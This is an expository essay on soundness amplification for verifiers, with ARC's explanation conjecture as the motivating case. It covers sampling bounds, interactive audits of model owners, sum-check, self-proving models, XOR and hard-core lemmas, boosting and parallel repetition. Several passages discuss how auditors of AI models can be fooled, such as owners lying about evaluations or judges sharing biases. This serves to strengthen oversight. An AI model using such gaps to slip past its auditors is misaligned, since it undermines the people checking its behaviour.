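| 1 in a billion | about 4.6 billion | about 20.7 billion |

Repeating a check quickly raises confidence in a bound on the failure rate, but barely improves the bound itself. Reducing the chance that the bound is wrong from 1% to one in a billion takes 4.5 times as many samples, while lowering the bound from 1% to one in a million takes ten thousand times as many.

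After 4.6 million clean samples, the network that handles ten million requests a day could still be failing almost ten times a day. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once a year, we would need about 17 billion clean samples, or 4.6 years of its own traffic. A busier or quieter network would also need 4.6 years of its traffic, because the number of samples required is ln(100), or about 4.6, times the number of requests in a year.

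The damaged pump circuit fails on one input in 256, so 459 random inputs miss the fault with probability 17%. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the circuit's failure rate is below 1%. In the version with 128 inputs, the same damage affects one input in 2¹²⁸, and no feasible number of samples would find it. Although the fault affects very few inputs, it makes one of 383 facts false, so the random-skip verifier rejects that circuit with probability 382/383 in a single run. Repeating a check can only multiply the chance that a single run finds the fault.

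Measuring a failure rate takes more samples when the rate isn't close to zero. Telling 30% from 31%, or any two mid-range rates that differ by g, takes on the order of 1/g² samples. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an auditor can get help from a model's owner without trusting the owner. The auditor draws about 1/g² inputs, and the owner evaluates the model on all of them and reports the results. The auditor checks that the average of these results matches the claimed rate, then re-evaluates a random sample of about 1/g inputs. To shift the average by g, the owner would have to lie about a fraction g of the results, so about 1/g spot checks are likely to catch a lie. With a gap of one percentage point, the auditor evaluates on the order of a hundred outputs instead of ten thousand, which saves a lot of time if an expert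 has to do each evaluation.

The auditor still has to draw all 1/g² inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction can reduce this number when the inputs come from the outside world. They assume that the auditor collects the data after training and that the owner doesn't change the model afterwards. Their method also works when the owner and auditor judge outputs differently, as long as the gap is more than twice their average disagreement. Each quantity it certifies, including accuracy, fairness and harmlessness, is an average, so the auditor could still fail to draw a catastrophic input.

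### The sum-check protocol

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier asks a prover random questions over one or more rounds. Such a proof can establish a claim about every input without checking each one. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) emphasise in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* that its soundness is unconditional, meaning that it holds against every prover, however powerful and adaptable. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) introduced the central technique, the sum-check protocol, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*.

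A pump circuit with only two inputs is enough to show how it works. The top half computes x₁ AND x₂, and the bottom half computes (NOT x₁) OR (NOT x₂). Writing 1 for TRUE and 0 for FALSE, the expression 1 − x₁x₂ equals 1 exactly when the top half is FALSE, and x₁x₂ equals 1 exactly when the bottom half is FALSE. The product

g(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁x₂) · x₁x₂

therefore equals 1 on inputs that stop the pump and 0 on all others. The circuit is safe if the sum of g over all four inputs is 0. With n inputs this sum has 2ⁿ terms, and the protocol replaces it with n rounds of conversation and a single evaluation of g.

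The trick is to evaluate g at numbers other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101. An honest prover proceeds as follows:

1. The prover claims that the total is 0 and sends the polynomial p₁(X) = g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X − X². The verifier checks that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = 0. It then picks a random number, say 5, and works out p₁(5) = −20.
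2. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = −20. It sends p₂(X) = g(5, X) = 5X − 25X². The verifier checks that p₂(0) + p₂(1) = −20, picks another random number, say 3, and works out p₂(3) = −210.
3. The verifier computes g(5, 3) = (1 − 15) · 15 = −210 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

If we damage the circuit by removing the NOT on x₁ in the bottom half, the bad-input polynomial becomes h(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁)x₂. Its total is 1, because the input (0, 1) stops the pump. A dishonest prover claims that the total is still 0. The true first polynomial is (1 − X)², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so sending it would show that the claim is false. The prover has to send a different polynomial, and might reuse the intact circuit's X − X², which passes the check in step 1.

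But two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and these two agree only at 1 and 51. If the verifier picks any of the other 99 numbers, the prover has to defend a new false claim. If it picks 5, for example, the claim is that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = −20, when the true sum is 16. The prover has to lie again in the next round, for example by sending 5X − 25X², which agrees with the true polynomial at only two points. If the verifier then picks 3, the prover's polynomial gives −210. The verifier computes h(5, 3) = 168, which differs from −210 modulo 101, and rejects.

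A prover who starts with a false claim escapes detection only by getting lucky in some round. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a general bound on the soundness error, which is at most the sum of the polynomial's degrees in its variables, divided by the size of the prime. In the example this is (2 + 2)/101, or about 4%. Repeating the protocol would square that error, but choosing a larger prime takes less computation. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the error of a single run is below two in 10¹⁸. The prime also has to be larger than the number of possible inputs, because otherwise a circuit could have bad inputs and seem to have none, as would happen with exactly 101 bad inputs and the prime 101.

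### An interactive proof for property P

The same protocol works for ARC's property P, where the sum counts the hits and the claim is that there are none. A deep circuit written as a polynomial in its inputs alone would have a very high degree. One way to avoid this is to give every wire between gates its own variable. The polynomial is then a product with one factor per gate, and each factor is 1 if the gate's outputs match its inputs and 0 if they don't. Each hit corresponds to exactly one consistent way of filling in the wires, so the sum is still the number of hits.

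At n = 100, Neyman's circuits have a million gates and about three million such variables, so the protocol takes about three million rounds. Each wire leaves one gate and enters another, so each variable has degree at most 2, and the degrees add up to about six million. The prime must exceed 2²⁰⁰, the number of inputs that end in 100 zeros. The soundness error is therefore less than 2⁻¹⁷⁷. The prover sends about 225 megabytes in total, and the verifier's part would run on an ordinary computer.

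So property P already has an interactive proof with negligible error for every circuit, not just for 99% of random ones, and the proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. However, the prover has to compute sums with exponentially many terms, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for circuits in general.

The prover also cannot write down its side of the conversation in advance and hand it over as an explanation π. Its answers depend on the verifier's random numbers, which it must not know before it commits to a polynomial. A cheating prover who knew that the first number would be 51 could send X − X² for the damaged circuit and answer truthfully from then on. Nor could the prover list its answers to every possible question, because the second round alone would need more than 2²⁰⁰ entries.

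There is strong reason to doubt that every circuit has a short hint that would make the prover's work easy. With such a hint, the verifier could play both parts itself, so the hint would serve as a short static explanation for a randomised verifier. Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, explains that any constant number of rounds can be reduced to one, and that if all of coNP had proofs of that kind, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes built on top of NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists expect its levels to be different. Deciding P is coNP-hard, so a randomised verifier with a short explanation for every circuit would cause this collapse.

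ARC's conjecture still requires a short static explanation. It avoids this obstacle by allowing the verifier to be wrong about some circuits every time, whereas an interactive proof has only a small chance of being wrong about any given circuit. A proof of the conjecture would therefore provide something that the sum-check protocol cannot.

### Proofs about the outputs of learned models

The prover's task is enormous here because the claim covers every input. A network's behavior on a single input is easy to compute, and proving a claim about it can also take little computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum applied sum-check to a circuit layer by layer, reducing a claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input. For circuits that are not too deep, the honest prover takes polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than running the circuit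 would take. Reingold and colleagues later gave interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds for any polynomial-time computation that uses a small enough polynomial amount of memory.

These protocols use exact arithmetic modulo a prime, whereas neural networks use rounded decimals. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) explains why rounding is a problem. Over a finite set of numbers, a false polynomial almost always differs from the true one at a random point, and an exact check catches any difference. Over the real or complex numbers, the two values can differ by very little. A verifier that tolerates rounding errors has to accept such small differences, so a dishonest prover can shrink the error in its claim a little each round until the verifier no longer detects it.

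Bitan and colleagues had controlled this for sum-check earlier in 2026, and Das and colleagues extended the method to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. They keep every point the verifier asks about on the unit circle in the complex numbers, where they can bound how often a polynomial is small. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays above the tolerance at every step. Their protocol certifies that a claimed output y is within some distance Δ of the exact output C(x). The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose y is within a smaller distance Δ₀, and may accept or reject when the distance is between Δ₀ and Δ. Bringing Δ₀ closer to Δ requires extra bits of precision, and their number grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's depth.

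The protocol guarantees only that the network's answer y to input x was computed correctly, so it certifies harmful answers too. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of proof, neither of which shows that y is a good answer. A *proof of inference*, like this one, establishes that y is the model's true output on x, while a *proof of learning* establishes that somebody trained the model on certain data with certain settings.

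Many practical systems lack unconditional soundness. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for a service that scores the outputs of language models and proves that it used the promised model, distinguishes proofs from *arguments*. An argument is sound only against provers that run in polynomial time, and typically relies on a cryptographic assumption. If someone breaks the assumption, repeating the argument does not help, because the attack works every time.

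To certify that an answer is right, the verifier needs its own standard of correctness. Amit and colleagues train self-proving models to produce an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. They demonstrate this with a small language model that computes greatest common divisors, whose answers have short proofs. For example, the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, because 6 divides both numbers and 6 = 3 × 30 − 84, so any other common divisor must also divide 6 and cannot be larger.

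In the definition used by Amit and colleagues, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the soundness error, on any question. The model only has to succeed on average. It is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on questions drawn from some distribution, which means it is right at least β − s of the time. For example, if the model convinces the verifier on 90% of questions and s = 1%, it is right on at least 89%. A user with a particular question can also run the verifier on the model's answer to it. Repeating the check makes s as small as the user likes, but only further training raises β.

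In one of Amit and colleagues' training methods, the model learns from conversations that the verifier accepted, so it must already be able to get some accepted. They describe this as amplifying a model that can prove a few of its answers into one that can prove most of them. The bigger limitation is that someone has to design a verifier by hand for each task and prove that it is sound. That is possible for greatest common divisors, but nobody has formally defined a correct answer to most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

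### False positives that repetition can't remove

People could serve as the verifiers instead, but then the runs are no longer independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier guarantees for people questioning a language model assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its research agenda on complexity theory that human judges' biases are highly correlated, over time and between judges. If 1% of questions mislead every judge in the same way, a majority vote of a thousand judges is still wrong on those questions.

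A deterministic verifier is the extreme case because it gives the same answer on every run. The fixed-skip verifier will therefore accept the damaged pump circuit every time.

Adding coin flips to a verifier doesn't reduce the errors that are due to the circuits. Suppose that, among random circuits that lack the property, a randomised verifier always accepts 0.5% and accepts each of the others with probability 0.5%. Its error, averaged over circuits and coin flips, is just under 1%. Running it twice and requiring both runs to accept reduces the part of the error due to the coin flips from about 0.5% to about 0.0025%, but the part due to the circuits stays at 0.5% however many times the verifier is run.

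The 99% in ARC's conjecture is entirely of this second sort. Some of V's false positives will be circuits like Neyman's, which leave the first n bits alone and happen to have a hit among the rest. On a second run, V would find the same structure and accept again. Neyman expects that pushing the 99% closer to 100% would require V to check the circuit more thoroughly, which is different from repeating the same checks.

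There is also reason to think that no substitute for repetition could be as efficient. With fresh coins, each additional run cuts the error by a constant factor. Suppose some method could repeatedly halve V's error over random circuits, using a fixed polynomial amount of computation each time. By the earlier count of circuits, the number of halvings needed to eliminate all false positives grows only polynomially with n. The method would therefore give an efficient, perfectly sound verifier, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, any method for raising V's 99% must either stop working at some point or need much more computation as the error shrinks. This argument doesn't rule out reducing the error to 2⁻ⁿ, which takes far fewer halvings.

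## Combining many instances

A deterministic verifier can get fresh randomness only from other circuits. Hardness amplification combines many independent instances of a problem into one larger problem. Its proofs turn a solver for the larger problem into a solver for a single instance.

Let f be a function that gives the right yes-or-no answer for every instance, a string of n bits. For example, the string might describe a circuit, and f might be "yes" if the circuit has some property. A *solver* is a program meant to compute f. In the theorems, solvers are also circuits, and their size is the number of gates. We call f *δ-hard* for size s if every solver with at most s gates is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the instances.

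### Answering k questions at once

A solver that is right on 99% of instances, run separately on k random ones, gets them all right with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for k = 100 and 0.004% for k = 1,000. By the *direct product theorem*, if no solver of a given size is right on more than 99% of instances, then no much smaller solver can do much better than 0.99ᵏ on k instances, even if it looks at all of them before answering. Goldreich, Nisan and Wigderson (1995), in *On Yao's XOR-Lemma*, prove it in this form: if f is δ-hard for size s, then for every ε, a solver of size at most s · poly(ε/n) answers all k instances correctly with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ + ε. Here poly(ε/n) is some fixed power of ε/n, so the smaller ε is, the smaller the solvers the theorem covers.

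Multiplying probabilities doesn't prove this, because the solver's answer about one instance may depend on the others. With two instances, y and z, and δ = 1%, all possible pairs form a grid with a row for each y and a column for each z. The solver's answer about y is wrong on at least 1% of each column, and its answer about z is wrong on at least 1% of each row. But both kinds of error could fall on the same 1% of pairs, and the solver would then get both answers right on 99% of pairs, more than the 98.01% that multiplying would give.

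The proof rules out such a coincidence by using the old solver, which works on pairs, to build a new solver for single instances. We give the new solver a list of instances z whose right answers we already know. Given a new y, it pairs y with each z on the list, runs the old solver on every pair, and throws away the pairs where the answer about z is wrong. If the old solver's errors on y and z always coincided, its answer about y would be right in every remaining pair. The new solver would then get every y right, which is impossible because f is 1%-hard. In general, the chance that both answers are right is the chance that z's is right, times the chance that y's is right given that z's is. Hardness limits the first factor directly, and the new solver shows that it limits the second factor too.

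The loss in size comes from the list. For some y, the old solver may rarely be right about z, so the list must be long enough to leave some usable pairs. Its length grows like a power of n/ε, and the new solver runs the old one once for each entry. This loss does not compound. Goldreich and his co-authors add one instance at a time and arrange the argument so that each extra instance lowers the size limit by only about n gates.

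The loss still matters if we want a tiny ε, because the theorem covers no solvers once ε is below 1/s. Drucker avoids this in *Nondeterministic Direct Product Reductions and the Success Probability of SAT Solvers* by making a stronger assumption, that f is mildly hard even for nondeterministic circuits. These circuits receive a helpful hint along with the instance, much as a verifier receives an explanation. The direct product is then extremely hard for ordinary randomised solvers that are only polynomially smaller than these circuits.

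Solving k instances can take much less than k times the work of solving one. The hardest functions of n bits need on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, and Uhlig proved that a circuit of the same order of size can compute such a function on many inputs at once. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) discusses this result. The direct product theorem applies to solvers that are too small to compute f even once. Their chance of getting all k instances right falls exponentially with k.

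### Asking only for the parity

*Yao's XOR lemma* asks for a single bit, namely whether the number of "yes" answers among the k instances is odd. A solver that handles each instance separately gets this parity right whenever it makes an even number of mistakes. Jaiswal (2014), in *On Uniform Reductions between Direct Product and XOR Lemmas*, gives the probability as 1/2 + (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2. For δ = 1%, the two tasks compare as follows:

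| Instances k | All k answers right | Parity right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% |
| 500 | 0.66% | 50.002% |
| 1,000 | 0.0043% | 50.00000008% |

According to the lemma, a much smaller solver cannot do noticeably better than the values in the last column. Yao presented the lemma only in talks, and Levin published the first proof.

Princeton University's *Amplifying Hardness* (2006), a set of lecture notes, has a version with explicit constants. If f is δ-hard for size S, and ε is more than 2(1 − δ)ᵏ, then getting the parity right with probability 1/2 + ε takes at least

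ε² S / (100 log(1/δε))

gates. Take δ = 1%, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001. If f is 1%-hard for solvers with 10²⁰ gates, then getting the parity right 50.01% of the time takes at least 500 million gates. The lemma reduces the possible accuracy from 99% to 50.01%, but it covers only solvers about 200 billion times smaller.

Anyone who could correctly predict the parity of 1,000 answers 50.01% of the time could build a solver that is right on more than 99% of single instances, though the solver would be 200 billion times as large as the predictor.

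Goldreich and colleagues wanted a "dream version" of the lemma, with an error far smaller than any 1/poly(n) and only a polynomial loss in size. Nobody knew how to prove it when they wrote, and Rudich had found an obstacle. The usual proofs treat the parity solver as a black box and use only its answers. Those answers aren't enough to distinguish, in polynomial time, a solver with an exponentially small advantage from one with no advantage.

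Parity has another drawback for problems in NP, as Bogdanov and Trevisan explain. To prove that exactly one of two instances has the answer "yes", we have to prove the "no" as well, and NP problems need not have short proofs of "no". O'Donnell therefore replaced parity with *monotone* functions, whose value never changes from "yes" to "no" when one of the k answers changes from "no" to "yes". Proofs of the "yes" answers are then enough to prove that the function's value is "yes". This also works for verifiers, because the claim "all k circuits have the property" is monotone and k separate explanations can support it.

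Researchers have extended these theorems to other kinds of resource limits. *Direct Product Theorems for Randomized Query Complexity* (2025) covers solvers limited only in how many input bits they read. *Optimal XOR Lemmas for Information Complexity* (2026) covers two people who each hold part of the input and are limited in how much information they exchange. The second result has an exception for functions where each person can combine their own parts beforehand.

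### Where the hard instances are

*Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma* shows that if every small solver for f is wrong on at least 1% of instances, then there is a fixed set H, containing about 1% of the instances, on which no solver below a somewhat smaller size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The same H works for all of these solvers, even if they are wrong about different instances and every instance is easy for some solver. f may still be easy outside H.

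Such a set is easy to find for any single solver. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, describes combining the instances that the solver gets wrong with an equal number that it gets right, so that the solver is right on exactly half of the set. The lemma is surprising because one set works against all small solvers at once.

The Princeton notes prove this with a game. An examiner chooses a probability distribution over instances, and a builder chooses a small solver. The builder wins points according to how far the solver beats guessing on the examiner's instances, and the examiner loses the same number. To keep the examiner from concentrating on too few instances, no instance may be more than 1/δ times as likely as in a uniform draw (100 times for δ = 1%). By von Neumann's min-max theorem, it makes no difference who moves first in such a game, as long as both players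 may randomise.

Let the builder move first, by choosing a random mixture of small solvers. The examiner can respond like this:

1. Draw many solvers from the mixture and combine them into one large solver that takes a majority vote. If the individual solvers are small enough, the large one still has at most s gates.
2. Since f is δ-hard for size s, the majority is wrong on at least a fraction δ of the instances. Choose instances only from among these mistakes.
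3. On these instances, a random solver from the mixture has almost no advantage. Wherever its chance of being right is noticeably above one half, the majority is almost certainly right too, so hardly any such instances are among the mistakes.

The examiner can therefore keep the payoff of every mixture close to zero. By the min-max theorem, the examiner can do just as well by moving first, choosing one distribution of instances that works against every small solver. Sampling instances at random from this distribution gives the set H.

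The earlier bound for majority votes implies that solvers that are right 51% of the time need about 69,000 votes for an error of one in a million, so each solver has to be about 69,000 times smaller than s. In general, the best known version of the lemma, as Kumar states it, covers solvers of size proportional to s · γ²/log(1/δ), where γ is the advantage over guessing.

Impagliazzo asked in 1995 why arguments of this type always lose size. Blanc and colleagues proved that the loss of γ² is unavoidable for the hard-core lemma. Their proof starts from majority voting. In an election with 10,001 voters who each toss a coin, one person's vote predicts the winner 50.4% of the time. Under any reweighting of the possible outcomes that isn't too extreme, some single vote still has an advantage on the order of one over the square root of the number of voters. Yet even half of the votes predict the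 winner less than 80% of the time. So one vote is enough for an advantage of γ, but high accuracy takes on the order of 1/γ² votes. Blanc and colleagues turn this into a statement about circuits by replacing each vote with a function that is hard to compute. Kumar found a much shorter proof that covers nearly all values of γ, using a random function of the first few input bits. It is still not known whether the XOR lemma also has to lose size.

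### From the hard-core lemma to the XOR lemma

Bogdanov and Trevisan derive the XOR lemma from the hard-core lemma in a few lines. Among k random instances, the probability that none is in the hard-core set H is (1 − δ)ᵏ. Otherwise at least one is in H, and to a small solver its answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Adding a random bit to any parity makes the result random, so the parity of all k answers should be unpredictable too.

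To make this exact, suppose that a small solver did predict the parity in these cases, with an advantage above ε. Fix all the instances except one in H, choosing the values for which the solver does best, and build their k − 1 correct answers into it. Subtracting these answers from the predicted parity leaves a prediction of f on the remaining instance. This gives a small solver with an advantage above ε on H, which contradicts the hard-core lemma. Hence the parity solver is right with probability at most

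1/2 + (1 − δ)ᵏ + ε.

For δ = 1%, the middle term falls below one in a million at k = 1,375 instances. *Hardness Amplification* (Akbari, 2011) uses a hard-core set twice as large, which changes the term to (1 − 2δ)ᵏ/2, as in the table, and reduces the number of instances needed to 650.

*General Hardness Amplification of Predicates and Puzzles* (Holenstein and Schoenebeck, 2018) proves the XOR lemma using a hard set that can depend on the solver. Such a set is much easier to find than a single set that is hard for every solver. The proof also works for interactive protocols, where a solver can't go back and change an earlier message.

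### Boosting, and what it would ask of explanations

In machine learning, the same mathematics is called *boosting*. A boosting algorithm starts with a weak learner, a procedure that finds predictors slightly better than guessing. It trains one predictor, gives more weight to the cases that predictor got wrong, trains another on the reweighted cases, and so on, then combines the predictors by a vote. As Blanc and colleagues recount, Klivans and Servedio noticed that the hard-core lemma is a boosting theorem in reverse. If no hard-core set exists, every large set of instances has a weak predictor, and a vote among such predictors can be right on 99% of all instances.

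The condition is demanding because it requires a weak predictor for every reweighting the algorithm might produce. A predictor that is right on 99% of cases doesn't meet it. If the algorithm puts half of the total weight on the 1% of cases that the predictor gets wrong, the predictor is right only half the time. Taking a vote among many predictors that fail on the same cases doesn't help. *Smooth* boosting relaxes the condition by limiting the weight on any one case. But to reduce the error below δ, it must still be able to raise weights to about 1/δ times their original values.

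Boosting explanations would mean finding a new explanation that beats guessing on the cases where the earlier ones failed. In the damaged pump circuit, the explanation "the halves mirror each other" predicts TRUE for every input and is right on 255 of 256. Boosting would then give half the total weight to the one input it gets wrong, which stops the pump. A second explanation could beat guessing under this weighting only if it accounted for the missing NOT.

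That is easy once somebody knows the failing input, but boosting needs a failure to put weight on, so sampling is still necessary to find one. Mistaken labels are also a problem. Blanc and colleagues mention that AdaBoost, a popular boosting algorithm, performs badly on noisy data, and that others attribute this to the heavy weight it can put on a few examples. If people misjudge 1% of a network's outputs, a good explanation will appear to fail on exactly those outputs, and boosting will put more weight on them.

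Verifiers for ARC's property P, that a reversible circuit has no hits, could be combined without a vote. If V₁, V₂ and so on are all complete, a combined verifier can require all of them to accept. It still accepts every circuit with P, and it wrongly accepts a circuit only if every one of them does. If V₁ has false positives on 1% of random circuits, and V₂ rejects half of those false positives, the error falls to 0.5%. About 93 such halvings would bring it to 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

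The 99% conjecture provides only V₁. It doesn't imply that any verifier does well on the circuits that fool V₁, and at some point there may be no further verifiers to add. Neyman's circuits that leave the first n bits unchanged are a hard-core set for verifiers if nothing a verifier could check distinguishes the ones that have P from the ones that don't. But these circuits are far too rare to prevent boosting from reaching 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at n = 100.

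### Recovering f from a solver for tuples

The proof by Goldreich and colleagues needs a list of instances with known answers. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues (2008), in *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems*, do without one. They start with a program F that answers whole tuples of k instances and gets everything right on a fraction ε of tuples, say 1%. On the others it may produce nonsense. Their algorithm works as follows:

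1. Pick a random set A of k/2 instances, add k/2 more at random, and run F on all k. Keep its answers on A as reference answers.
2. To answer a new instance x, draw random tuples that contain both A and x. Run F on each until its answers on A match the reference answers, then output its answer on x.

F solves the first tuple with probability about ε, in which case the reference answers are right. If they are right and F gives the same k/2 answers in another tuple, F is very likely to be right about nearly everything in that tuple, including x.

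A solver built from wrong reference answers may be useless, so the algorithm makes a list of O(1/ε) solvers. With probability at least 3/4, at least one of them is right on all but a fraction δ = O(log(1/ε)/k) of single instances. Jaiswal gives a simple example of why one solver isn't enough. Suppose F answers "all no" on half of the tuples and "all yes" on the other half. F is then a 50% solver for both the always-"no" function and the always-"yes" function, and we need outside information to know which one we wanted.

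When k is large, only an excellent solver can get even 1% of tuples entirely right. A solver that answers each instance separately with error δ gets a whole tuple right with probability about e^(−δk). This equals ε when δ is ln(1/ε)/k, and Impagliazzo and colleagues recover a solver with that error, up to a constant factor. Obtaining a solver with an error of one in a million would require an F that gets 1% of tuples entirely right when each tuple contains on the order of 4.6 million instances.

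This is a problem in coding theory. The list of all N = 2ⁿ values of f is a message, the list of right answers to all tuples is its encoding, and F is a badly damaged copy of that encoding. Producing a short list of candidates instead of one answer is *list decoding*. The encoding is extremely long because it has one entry per tuple, and a tuple of 1,000 instances of 1,000 bits each is a million bits long. Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that a carefully chosen subset of the tuples is enough, and that the combined input then needs to be only a constant factor longer than a single instance. *List Decoding with Double Samplers* (2018) used a much sparser family of tuples, but its decoder was neither local nor efficient enough for hardness amplification. A local decoder can find one value of f by reading only a small part of the encoding.

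Dikstein, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) come close to the theoretical limit in *High Rate Efficient Local List Decoding from HDX*. They start with a function that every solver of size S gets wrong on at least a fraction 1/n^A of n-bit inputs, for some constant A. They use it to construct a function that no solver of size S · poly(ε/n) gets right with probability above 1/2 + ε. The new function's inputs are only slightly longer, at n(1 + o(1)) bits, and a polynomial-time program that can look up values of the old function can compute the new one. The advantage ε can be almost as small as 2^(−√n).

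Their construction uses *high-dimensional expanders*, sparse networks of points in which even the neighbours of a single point are well connected to each other. The points stand for instances, and the code records the values of f on many small, overlapping groups of points. The decoder first produces a short list of candidate answers for each group, and nearly all of these lists contain the correct one. It then picks a starting group and assumes one of its candidates is right. To find f(x), it moves through overlapping groups until it reaches one that contains x. At each step it keeps the candidates that agree, on the overlap, with those it kept before. Keeping all the close candidates makes the error grow only in proportion to the number of steps, whereas keeping just one could double the error at every step. The expander guarantees that candidates which agree on an overlap nearly always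 agree on the rest of the group.

When ε is at most 1/log N, the code is longer than the message by a factor polynomial in 1/ε, the decoder reads a number of symbols polynomial in 1/ε, and the list has about 1/ε² entries. For a fixed ε, the team's second code is longer than the message by a constant factor. That constant is 2^(O(1/ε³)), and 1/ε³ is already 1,000 for ε = 0.1, so the result shows what is possible for very long messages but is not practical. The team also proves that any such code whose length is a constant multiple of the message's needs at least on the order of log N/ε queries.

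The user of any of these decoders still has to find the right solver on the list. A few instances with known answers would help, as would an interactive proof for some problems. Hirahara and Shimizu (2020), in *Nearly Optimal Average-Case Complexity of Counting Bicliques Under SETH*, use an interactive proof as the core of a direct product theorem for the natural problem of counting bicliques in random graphs. A biclique consists of two groups of points with every point in one joined to every point in the other. They show that, under a standard hypothesis about how slow algorithms for logical satisfiability must be, no algorithm much faster than the best known one can count correctly in all of O(ε log n) random graphs with probability above n^(−ε).

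### Explanations for k circuits

We can also combine k independent random circuits into one claim, "all k circuits have P", and check it with a 99%-sound verifier V. We give V each circuit with its own explanation, and accept the claim only if V accepts every time. Each circuit has at most a 1% chance of having an explanation that V would accept. Since the circuits are independent, the chance that all k have such an explanation is at most 0.01ᵏ, which is one in a million for three circuits.

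Here the proof only requires multiplying probabilities. Whoever writes the explanations may study all the circuits together, but that can't produce an acceptable explanation for a circuit that has none. If many bad circuits had acceptable explanations that were merely hard to find, the proof would need a direct product theorem. Holenstein and Schoenebeck treat this case as a puzzle whose setter can check solutions, though the solver may not be able to. If no efficient algorithm solves a random puzzle with probability above 1%, then none solves k at once with probability above 0.01ᵏ + ε, for a negligible ε.

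Either way, the small error applies to the claim about all k circuits. Suppose a company buys three pump controllers. Two have P and come with good explanations, and the third is a random circuit. V accepts the first two, so the combined check fails whenever V wrongly accepts the third, which can happen 1% of the time. If all three are random circuits, the chance that V wrongly accepts at least one can be as high as 3%. The one-in-a-million figure would be useful if the controllers backed each other up, so that the pump stopped only when all three failed. Even then, their faults would have to be independent, and three networks trained on the same data may well share a fault.

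The XOR and hard-core lemmas don't help V either. They apply only to problems that every small solver often gets wrong, but a program that always answers "no" decides P correctly for nearly all random circuits, because almost none of them have P. V has to accept the rare circuits that do have P, and these barely affect an average over random circuits.

We also can't lower the error for one particular circuit C by checking it together with companion circuits. If the companions are random, they almost certainly lack P, so the combined verifier rejects the claim even when C has P. If we choose companions known to have P, they pass, and the result depends on C alone, with the same 1% error. Companions would help only if they had P whenever C does and still behaved like fresh random circuits, and making them would take something like a random self-reduction.

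## Where direct products and repetition fail

When a check is repeated in sequence with fresh coins, the error probabilities of the runs multiply, so the overall error shrinks. Running the copies in parallel saves rounds and, with a single prover, reduces error just as well, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Berman, Haitner and Tsfadia (2019), in *A Tight Parallel-Repetition Theorem for Random-Terminating Interactive Arguments*, recall that if a cheating prover passes one copy with probability at most s, it passes k parallel copies with probability at most sᵏ. This bound can fail when there are two provers, or when soundness depends on the prover's limited computing power. Direct products can also fail, and several of the ways they fail apply to trained networks.

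### Two provers who coordinate their answers

Some protocols use two provers and question them separately. In 1991 Feige described a game in which asking twice as many questions does not strengthen the guarantee.

A referee sends a random bit x to Alice and a random bit y to Bob. Each either passes or names a bit. They win if one passes and the other names the bit the passing player received. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk during the game.

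*Guess your neighbor's input* (Schmidt, Storgaard and colleagues, 2025) shows that Alice and Bob win at most half of the time. If each player's move depends only on the bit they receive, the number of bit pairs on which exactly one player passes is zero, two or four. If it is zero or two, the players lose on at least two of the four possible pairs. If it is four, the same player always passes, and the other guesses a bit they haven't seen and is wrong half of the time. Tossing coins doesn't help, because it only mixes strategies of this kind.

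Now the referee plays two games at once, sending x₁ and x₂ to Alice and y₁ and y₂ to Bob. We might expect them to win both games a quarter of the time at best. But they can do this:

- In game 1, Alice passes and Bob names y₂, his own bit from game 2.
- In game 2, Bob passes and Alice names x₁, her own bit from game 1.

Bob and Alice are both right if x₁ = y₂ and both wrong otherwise, so they win both games or lose both, each with probability 1/2. The strategy works because an answer in one game can depend on a question from the other. If the referee waited for the answers to game 1 before asking about game 2, Bob wouldn't know y₂ in time, and the chance of winning both would fall to 1/4.

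Like Feige's game, a variant of Fortnow's game in Holenstein's *Parallel repetition* is no harder to win when played twice in parallel. Players win the variant with probability 2/3 in both cases.

Playing more games in parallel does eventually lower the players' chance of winning them all. Schmidt and colleagues found by computer search that the best chance of winning three of Feige's games at once is 5/16, compared with 1/8 if the games were independent. For an even number n of games, the best chance is 2^(−n/2), because the players can do no better than pair up the games and use the same trick on each pair. That is about one in a thousand for twenty games and one in a million for forty.

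Raz proved in 1998 that something similar holds for every two-player game. If the players can't win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning n parallel copies falls exponentially with n, but the rate can be much slower than for independent games. Song (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three*, quotes Holenstein's later version of the bound:

Pr[win all n] ≤ exp(−c · g³n / (1 + ℓ)).

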